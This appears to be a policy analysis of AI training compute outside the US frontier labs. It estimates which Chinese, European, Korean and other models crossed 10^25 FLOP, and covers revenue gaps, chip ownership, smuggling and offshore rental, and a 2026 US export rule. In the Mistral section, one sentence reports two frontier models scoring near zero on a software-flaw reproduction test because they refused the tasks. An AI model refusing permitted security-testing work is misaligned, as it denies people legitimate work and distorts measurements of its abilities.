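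The number of active parameters determines how many tokens a developer can use before pre-training reaches 10^25 FLOP:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 34 trillion |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 42 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 52 trillion |
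| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 104 trillion |

Training K3 very probably took more than 10^25 FLOP. Barely more data than K2 used would have been enough to pass that level, and DeepSeek used two to three times that much data for its 2026 models. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro (33 trillion), it would have taken about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. About 6,000 H100s could do that in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

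For about two years, most developers of open-weight models had worked mainly on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and most of their models stayed near a trillion parameters, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. With K3, Moonshot went back to making the model itself bigger.

Anyone can download K3's weights. However, the licence requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if their annual revenue exceeds $20 million, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese article about an Epoch study of AI revenue.

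Z.ai about doubled the size of its model between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 while raising the compute per token by only about a quarter. *GLM-5* (2026) reports 744 billion total parameters, up from 355 billion, and 40 billion active parameters, up from 32 billion. A limit on total parameters would restrict this design much more than a limit on compute would.

Z.ai has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. It published the weights of a lighter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, in August 2026.

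### Chinese models above the line

Several Chinese companies passed 10^25 FLOP before DeepSeek and Moonshot, which get most of the attention abroad. Epoch AI's 2025 list of 33 models above that level includes four from China. The largest is Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though that estimate is rough. ByteDance's Doubao-pro used 2.5 × 10^25, an earlier version of GLM-4 used 1.2 × 10^25, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra used 1.1 × 10^25. Epoch grades these three estimates as high-precision because it could calculate them from parameter counts and the amount of training data.

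Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, a model of about a trillion parameters, in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP but marks the figure as speculative. Alibaba sells access to the model and has not released its weights.

A company that has trained one model above a compute limit will not necessarily train another. Epoch estimates that Z.ai's GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, used 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, little more than a third of the compute of the early GLM-4. A law covering any company that has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP would include Z.ai because of GLM-4, but a halt on new training runs above that limit would not have stopped GLM-4.7.

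The runs are smaller partly because of the mixture-of-experts design. According to a Stanford analysis described in The Decoder, Chinese developers moved to this design in response to American restrictions on chip exports. The restrictions may have pushed them towards models that a compute threshold is less likely to cover.

There is much less public evidence about the largest current training runs at ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax. ByteDance is the most important unknown of the four because it has a large cloud business and a known run above 10^25 FLOP. No estimate for a Chinese model comes near 10^26 FLOP, which SpaceXAI passed with Grok 3 and Grok 4.

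### Chips for training and chips for customers

Chinese developers publish less about their chips than about their models. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so these developers have a reason to say little about the chips they use.

Huawei's chips can handle at least part of the work of training large models. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports post-training of DeepSeek-V4 models on an Ascend SuperPOD, a large system of linked Huawei chips. The post-training changed all of the models' parameters, which is more demanding than adjusting a small add-on but much less work than pre-training a model of that size.

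When Moonshot launched K3, it had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them, according to genaiassembling. A developer short of chips has to choose between serving customers and building its next model.

DeepSeek uses more than 70 per cent of its compute for training, according to 张, while inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. DeepSeek can do this partly because its models have open weights, so other companies can download them and run them on their own chips. Those companies collect most of the money, and only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek, but it also needs fewer chips for inference. It could therefore do larger training runs than the size of its fleet suggests.

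### Revenue and future runs

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. 张 lists annualised figures of about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. These total $11 billion, compared with about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI.

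Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, almost as much as the six Chinese companies together earn from AI sales in a year. Even if they put all that revenue into a single developer, it could not pay for an American-sized programme.

A final training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at OpenAI's 2025 prices. Each of the six companies earns several times that in a year, though most of the revenue goes to other costs and they may pay more than OpenAI for scarce chips. Low revenue makes it hard for them to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would not keep them below the thresholds that lawmakers have discussed.

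The comparison is less meaningful for ByteDance and Alibaba, because their figures mainly cover sales of access to models and leave out much of their other AI business. They can also pay for training with money from advertising and shopping, but that money is running short. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had a free cash flow of minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, down from plus 170 billion a year earlier. The figures come from Rhodium Group, an American research firm, as reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

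The start-ups depend on investors. Rhodium found that Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. This would pay for many training runs of 10^26 FLOP, but it is split among four companies and is only about half of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

The Chinese laboratories may find it difficult to raise as much again. Investors valued DeepSeek at 163 times its annualised revenue and Moonshot at 50 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic. DeepSeek's multiple may be too high, because Rhodium put its revenue at $500 million, half the figure in Epoch's study. Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) reports that Rhodium's Logan Wright expects the Chinese laboratories to depend heavily on a favourable stock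 market, which he considers a risky bet in China.

The state could make up some of the difference, but so far it has concentrated on hardware. State-linked sources provided more than 60 per cent of the capital invested in Chinese AI chips and servers. TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować* reports that Wright doubts the government will want to fund the frontier laboratories directly.

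Some Chinese developers may also catch up in revenue. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. OpenAI and Anthropic grew more slowly in percentage terms over roughly the same months, but their combined revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion (Epoch AI, 2026), an increase of about $75 billion compared with Z.ai's $1.5 billion.

### How many months behind

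Published estimates of the lag for recent models range from three to seven months. They differ mainly because they compare different groups of models on different tasks.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 8 points. Scores on the index usually rise by 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap would equal almost seven months, which seems inconsistent with the four-month estimate.

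A model's gap in points can grow while its lag in months stays the same, because the top score rises in jumps. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, in November. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. K2.6's gap to the top score grew from about 6 points to almost 8, but it was still five months behind Gemini 3 Pro.

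Epoch's four-month gap is between open and closed models, not between China and the United States. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 have open weights, and Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed. The two gaps were similar in the spring of 2026, because the leading open models were Chinese and Alibaba's closed models were no better. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, released as a preview on the same day as K2.6, scored 150.2.

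An older comparison by Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to The Decoder. The gap may have narrowed since then, but some of the difference from the four-month figure could arise because the two comparisons cover different groups and dates.

The lag appears longer for cyberattack skills. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind closed ones on its cyber index, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model.

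The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which came out in June, and put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The four-month figure comes from narrow cyber tasks, where GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The seven-month figure comes from longer exercises in simulated computer networks, where it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. The longer lag is more relevant to the risk of a model carrying out a whole attack by itself.

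AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, so the gap has shrunk on its tests. But AISI measures the lag by finding the older closed model that an open model has just matched, which doesn't account for how far the newest closed models have moved ahead. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those jumps will lengthen the measured lag only if open models take longer to match them.

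The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's result, since models a few months apart can differ greatly in strength when frontier models are improving quickly.

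*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that DeepSeek's own V4-Pro model trails the frontier by about 3 to 6 months in reasoning. DeepSeek bases this estimate on standard benchmarks, which may overstate an open-weight model's abilities if its developer has tuned the model to them.

### Close behind or following

In July 2026, Fortune (2026) described "a remarkable closing of the gap" despite the export controls. Moonshot's K3 is the best single piece of evidence for that view. At its release, K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and second to Claude Fable 5 on another, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Unlike DeepSeek with R1, Moonshot also did not price K3 as a cheap substitute for American models.

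After Z.ai's stock market debut, its co-founder Tang Jie warned that the gap with the United States "may actually be widening", according to The Standard's *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains*. He said this before K3 came out, but the gap in investment, which gave him reason to worry, has barely changed. Capital Group, an investment firm, expects big American technology companies to make $791 billion of capital investments in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts to make $118 billion. The American total would be 6.7 times the Chinese one, down from about 7.5 times in 2025, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026).

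Both views can be right, because models with similar capabilities can differ greatly in training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out about five months after Grok 4 and scored only one point lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that it used less than 1 per cent of Grok 4's training compute. Grok 4 is an extreme case, and its compute figure is speculative. But GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored 3.5 points higher.

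Better algorithms explain some of this. Developers that follow the leader also spend less, because they can see which methods worked and may train on the leader's outputs. A halt on American frontier training would therefore slow Chinese developers too if they depend heavily on following, but they could keep improving if their results come mostly from their own algorithms.

Despite the chip shortage, Chinese developers have not fallen more months behind so far on the measures that cover more than one date. But the shortage seems to have kept their training runs small. Even if Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, pre-training K3 would have taken only about a twenty-fourth of the compute that SpaceXAI had used for Grok 4 a year earlier.

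## Developers in the rest of the world

Many countries outside the United States and China have companies or public institutes that make large language models. Some train their models from scratch, while others download an open-weight model and train it a little further, which takes far less compute. A halt on large training runs would mostly affect those that train from scratch, and few of them have used close to 10^25 FLOP in a training run.

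### Mistral

The French company Mistral AI has come closest to the frontier. It released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) dates the general release to 5 November. The model has 1.05 trillion parameters, with 52 billion active for each token, though some reports on the preview gave 49 billion. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*.

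No token count for Large 4 has turned up, so the estimate has to start from the hardware. If each chip has a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second and the run lasted 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the total is:

3,800 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The 100 days are an assumption, but Large 4 very probably took more than 10^25 FLOP, because the same chips would pass that total in 34 days, or in 68 days at only 20 per cent utilisation.

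Mistral has more computing power than it did a year ago. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* reports that Large 3, from December 2025, has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and was trained from scratch on 3,000 H200 chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 100 days of training on those chips would come to about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the figure for Large 4.

Epoch AI estimates that Mistral used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train the first Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Large 2, both from 2024, and grades both estimates as low-precision. Mistral may therefore have used less compute for Large 3 than for Large 2. Its legal page, *Mistral Large 3.0*, lists Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" but gives no compute figure, so it doesn't establish whether training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP.

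Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4, il modello AI* puts Mistral's number of chips at 4,000 and reports that Pierre Stock of Mistral said Chinese competitors use two to three times as many. His claim is hard to reconcile with the Chinese models' published sizes. Mistral's 3,800 chips have roughly the computing power of 8,600 H100s, while about 6,000 H100s could have pre-trained Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 100 days on as much data as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Stock could still be right if the Chinese developers use weaker chips or finish their runs sooner.

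Mistral raised about $3.4 billion in September at a valuation of around $24 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk, says "significantly outperforms" any open-weight models* (2026). Samsung led the round. Anthropic spends about as much on compute and infrastructure each month as Mistral raised in that round. IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Mistral plans to have 1 GW of computing capacity by 2030, about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

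Mistral's Large 4 preview scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China. But Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists five Chinese open-weight models with higher scores. The best of them, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46 with about the same total number of parameters and fewer active ones, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, though the index may have changed slightly between the two tests.

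The preview of Mistral Large 4 may be weaker than the finished model, because Mistral was still training it. Its best result was 82 per cent on a test of reproducing and fixing software flaws, the highest score of any model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about zero on that test only because they refused the tasks. In early coding results, Large 4 was behind Astra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*.

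A limit of 10^25 FLOP would probably stop Mistral from training a successor to Large 4 on the same scale, but a limit of 10^26 would allow much larger training runs. The chips that trained Large 4 would take about eleven months to reach that higher limit.

### South Korea

South Korea has the most active government programme of the countries covered here. It began in 2025 as a competition between five teams, and it aims to produce models "developed from scratch using domestic technology", according to The Korea Times' *LG unveils 750 bil.-parameter frontier AI model K-EXAONE 2.0* (2026). In August 2026 the science ministry dropped the start-up Motif Technologies, leaving LG AI Research, the telephone company SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

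SK Telecom has published the most useful figures on compute. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and a planned pre-training run of about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips. With the same assumptions as for Mistral, that comes to:

512 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (6.05 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Training with 8-bit numbers would double the chips' peak speed, but even at that speed and 60 per cent utilisation, the planned run would stay below 10^25 FLOP.

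LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 is larger, with 750 billion parameters, up from 236 billion in LG's first entry, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG unveils K-Exaone 2.0, Korea’s largest open-source AI model*. 서's *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (2026) gives 37 billion active parameters. Both counts are close to those of Z.ai's GLM-5. K-EXAONE 2.0 would pass 10^24 FLOP after training on 4.5 trillion tokens and 10^25 after 45 trillion. A model of this size almost certainly passed 10^24. It seems unlikely to have passed 10^25, which would have taken as much data as DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash.

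Upstage and Motif chose smaller models, with 15 and 13 billion active parameters. Each model would have to be trained on more than 100 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

The best Korean model was 19 points behind the world's best on the Intelligence Index in January and 16 points behind in August, according to 이's *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. The ministry says Korea is catching up, but the August figure is for Motif 3, which scored 47, and the ministry eliminated Motif the day it announced the figures. The three remaining teams scored somewhere between 31 and 47, so they were 16 to 32 points behind.

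Motif's score of 47 isn't comparable to the 38 that Mistral got in October, because Artificial Analysis revised its index between the two scores.

The government is increasing its support from 768 B200s per team in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second. A single training run would need all 1,000 for about four months to reach 10^25 FLOP. That is possible within the six months of support, but it would leave little time for experiments or reinforcement learning. LG and SK Telecom can afford additional chips, so a Korean model above 10^25 FLOP is plausible in the next round.

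### Canada, the Gulf, Japan, India and Switzerland

The evidence on these countries is mostly from 2023 to 2025, and any of their developers may have trained larger models since.

Cohere, a company in Toronto, sells models to businesses. In March 2025 it released Command A, which has 111 billion parameters. Cohere has not said how many tokens it trained the model on, but 15 trillion would have been enough to reach 10^25 FLOP. Other developers were already training on that much data, so Command A could be above or below that threshold.

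Saudi Arabia is the only country besides the United States, China and France with a model on Epoch's list of runs above 10^25 FLOP. Its state oil company, Aramco, announced the Metabrain model in 2024, with 250 billion parameters and seven trillion "data points". If these were tokens, the usual formula gives 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, and a figure 5 per cent lower would take the model off the list. As with Nvidia's Nemotron, this model alone doesn't show that its developer is scaling.

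In the United Arab Emirates, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens in 2023. Its later models, through the end of 2025, had at most 34 billion parameters. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, built its K2 Think reasoning model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, then released a 70-billion-parameter model of its own, K2-V2, in December 2025.

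India's Sarvam AI took a similar path. The government chose it in April 2025 to build a national model from scratch. The next month Sarvam released Sarvam-M, a further-trained version of one of Mistral's small models. It released its own 105-billion-parameter model in February 2026. Even if this mixture-of-experts model had used every parameter for each token, it would have needed 16 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

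The scale of the largest public projects in Japan and Switzerland is easier to judge, because the institutes published details of their training. Japan's National Institute of Informatics trained LLM-jp-3, a 172-billion-parameter model, on 2.1 trillion tokens. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre to train Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 15 trillion tokens, and released it in September 2025.

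The table compares the models. A dash means there is no figure to use.

| Developer and model | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Large 4 | 1.05 trillion (52 billion) | – | 3.0 × 10^25, if 100 days | Yes | Very likely |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 675 billion (41 billion) | – | 1.0 × 10^25, if 100 days | Very likely | Unclear |
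| Aramco, Metabrain | 250 billion | 7 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Borderline |
| Swiss institutes, Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University, K2-V2 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 688 billion (33 billion) | – | 2.8 × 10^24, as planned | Very likely | No |
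| National Institute of Informatics, LLM-jp-3 | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| LG, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion (37 billion) | – | – | Very likely | Unlikely |
| Cohere, Command A | 111 billion | – | – | Very likely | Unclear |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 250 billion (15 billion) | – | – | Unclear | Very unlikely |
| Motif, Motif 3 | 314 billion (13 billion) | – | – | Unclear | Very unlikely |
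| Sarvam, 105B | 105 billion | – | – | Unclear | Very unlikely |

### Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

Google DeepMind, one of the strongest frontier developers in the world, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. DeepMind started in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with the Google Brain team in 2023.

We count Google DeepMind as American because Google pays for the work and owns the chips. An American order to Google could stop a Gemini training run wherever the researchers are. A British order could cover the London staff, but Google could continue the work with its researchers and data centres in the United States. Country statistics like those of Our World in Data don't settle which country the company belongs to, since they can count one model for both.

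Safe Superintelligence matters less for the count, because classifying it as Israeli would add a developer but no known large training run. When it launched in 2024, it described itself as an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Its classification could matter later if it trains a large model and only one of the two countries has a halt.

### National programmes without a frontier developer

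The simplest reason a national programme may not produce a frontier developer is lack of money. Renting 1,000 B200s for six months costs about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won (somewhat under $100 million) for all three Korean teams, according to Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정*. At its recent rate, Anthropic spends about 200 times as much on compute and infrastructure in six months.

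Governments also tend to divide their chips among several developers. Korea splits about 3,000 chips equally among its three teams. A single team with all of them could reach 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks. Competition gives the government more than one supplier and some protection if a team fails, but it makes each training run smaller.

A national programme may also have goals other than the highest possible capability, and a model can meet them while remaining far behind GPT-6 Astra. In Korea's second round, benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, and expert and user assessments for the other 60. Motif had the best benchmark result from any country outside the United States and China but came last overall, because it did worse on usability and practical application. The ministry praised Upstage for connecting its model to a Korean internet portal and for working with a Korean chip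 company.

A government that mainly wants a chatbot in its own language can have someone adapt an open-weight Chinese or French model instead of training one from scratch, as the first Sarvam release showed. Training from scratch gives more control over the data and the result, but it costs much more and may produce a weaker model.

Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the Korean government was considering overhauling its support so that Korean companies could compete with frontier developers, and that it would give details once it had settled the budget. The current plan is to choose two final teams in early 2027.

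### How many developers to count

Under a strict definition, the evidence supports counting only Mistral among developers outside the United States and China. It is the only one with both a 2026 model that very probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and clear evidence of more computing power than it used for its previous model.

Epoch defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute. By that definition, probably no developer in the rest of the world has a frontier model. Even Mistral would probably miss the top ten. Eleven models on Epoch's list from mid-2025 already have estimates above 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

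A loose definition would include anyone who has trained a general-purpose language model from scratch with more than 10^24 FLOP. Nine developers are known to have done this or very likely have: Mistral, LG, SK Telecom, Cohere, Aramco, the two Abu Dhabi institutes, Japan's National Institute of Informatics and the Swiss group. Upstage, Motif and Sarvam could bring the number to twelve. But most of the nine have only shown that they can train at that level. Apart from Mistral, the only developers with 2026 evidence of growing resources are South Korean.

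## Who owns and hosts the computing power

The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that these "hyperscalers", the largest cloud and data-centre companies, held 71 per cent of the computing power in its data at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Of the five, only Google and Meta have a leading frontier developer in-house. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use.

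Google owns about a quarter of the total computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPU chips provide almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100 equivalents. Meta owns about a tenth of the total. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together own a little over a third, though Oracle mainly rents its chips out.

In December 2025, the five leading developers were using 6.1 million H100e. Other companies owned the 2.9 million that OpenAI and Anthropic used, which is nearly half of the total. The share is a little higher if we include the chips that Meta rents.

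The five developers probably use less than half of the working chips, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest. The likely users of the rest include smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and makers of image, biology and robotics models. Chip owners would therefore still have plenty of customers during a halt on frontier training.

### What the ownership figures count

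Epoch's dataset covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon sold since 2022. Epoch estimates total sales from the chip makers' revenue, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, regardless of who trains models on them.

Epoch AI uses "ownership" to mean control rather than legal ownership. Outside investors own part of some of SpaceXAI's data centres, and will own part of Hyperion, a data centre Meta is building. A halt order addressed to the legal owner of the chips could go to an investment vehicle that doesn't control what the chips run.

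Buyers that Epoch doesn't list separately own a significant minority of the chips. The most important of these buyers are probably the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. CoreWeave, the largest, has 850 megawatts (MW) of active data centres and probably owned more computing power than SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. Government-backed projects outside the United States accounted for about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies rather than states seem to own most of those chips.

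The figures also count chips that weren't running yet. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but at least 4 million of these were probably not yet in operation. A chip maker records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach a data centre and be installed. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

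The lag between a chip's sale and its use matters because sales are growing so fast. The chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 equalled about 4 million H100s in computing power, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together were using. If a government banned all further sales, data centres would still be switching on previously sold chips for several months.

### Anthropic's landlords

Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Amazon and Google. Amazon runs its Indiana campus and owns the Trainium chips there, which it also designs. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to expand its use of both companies' chips by several gigawatts over the coming years, and it added CoreWeave as a supplier. It then rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second.

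If Anthropic did a training run at Colossus 1, a regulator could stop it by ordering SpaceX to refuse the run. But Anthropic could then try to move the run to Amazon or Google. Switching to a different kind of chip takes engineering work, though Anthropic already uses Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips. An order to the owners of the computing power would therefore have to cover all of Anthropic's suppliers. Since the four named here are American, a single American order could do that.

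The owners would have information that helps enforce such an order. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can calculate an upper limit on the compute the customer used for training. That limit would often be far above the actual amount, because customers also use rented chips for inference.

The company that signs the contract with a developer may not own the hardware. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out again to its own customers. There may be fewer companies between Anthropic and its chips in the future, as it planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

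### Shares by country

American companies own at least the 71 per cent of the world's AI compute that the hyperscalers hold. SpaceXAI's two Memphis data centres add almost 3 percentage points. CoreWeave adds perhaps another 4, if its chips use electricity about as efficiently as OpenAI's. American companies therefore probably own close to 80 per cent. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share has been falling.

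Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest estimate of where the chips are. Based on customs records and data on domestic production, it reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, similarly reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

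| Basis of the count | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the owner, end of 2025 | At least 71%, probably close to 80% | Just over 5% | Probably 15–20% |
| Location of the chips, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |

American companies often build data centres abroad, which would explain why they own more computing power than the United States hosts. A halt law that applied to American owners everywhere would cover more chips than one that applied only to data centres in the United States.

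China's two figures differ partly because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to 8 or 9 per cent. Trade statistics are further evidence of large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

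### How Chinese companies rent chips abroad

Neither row of the table includes the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that Chinese companies had access to 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million through foreign data centres. It expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that about three-quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia.

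Non-Chinese data-centre operators buy Nvidia chips, install them in Malaysia or Singapore, and sell computing time to Chinese developers, so the chips never enter China. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* relays a Financial Times report that both companies were training their newest language models this way. DeepSeek was an exception at the time because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export bans, but that may have changed. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for their latest models. If he is right, the companies must have rented or smuggled the chips, because the United States bars their export to China.

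Rented chips make up a larger share of China's training compute than of its total compute, because they sit in large clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they account for about a fifth of the total but a third of what China can use to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100e. ChinaTalk warns that its numbers are only illustrative, but 1.2 million H100e is about forty times what a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. If the estimate is even roughly right, Chinese developers already had enough rented hardware for such a run, though several companies share it and use some of it for inference.

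Among the overseas sites Epoch tracks that have links to Chinese tenants, three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, have about 94 per cent of the computing power. Malaysia could therefore interrupt a good deal of Chinese frontier training by acting against those three sites. China could instead order its own companies to stop, wherever their chips are.

### The American rule of November 2026

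For years it was unclear whether American export law allowed these rentals. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, BIS didn't say whether renting out computing time counted. BIS's older guidance on cloud computing had said that selling computing capacity was not subject to the export rules.

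BIS announced a rule on 15 November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries.

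The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score in these units is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit works out as:

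12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 H100s

That is tiny by frontier standards, since 760 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. An operator can't get round the limit by splitting a cluster between connected buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network.

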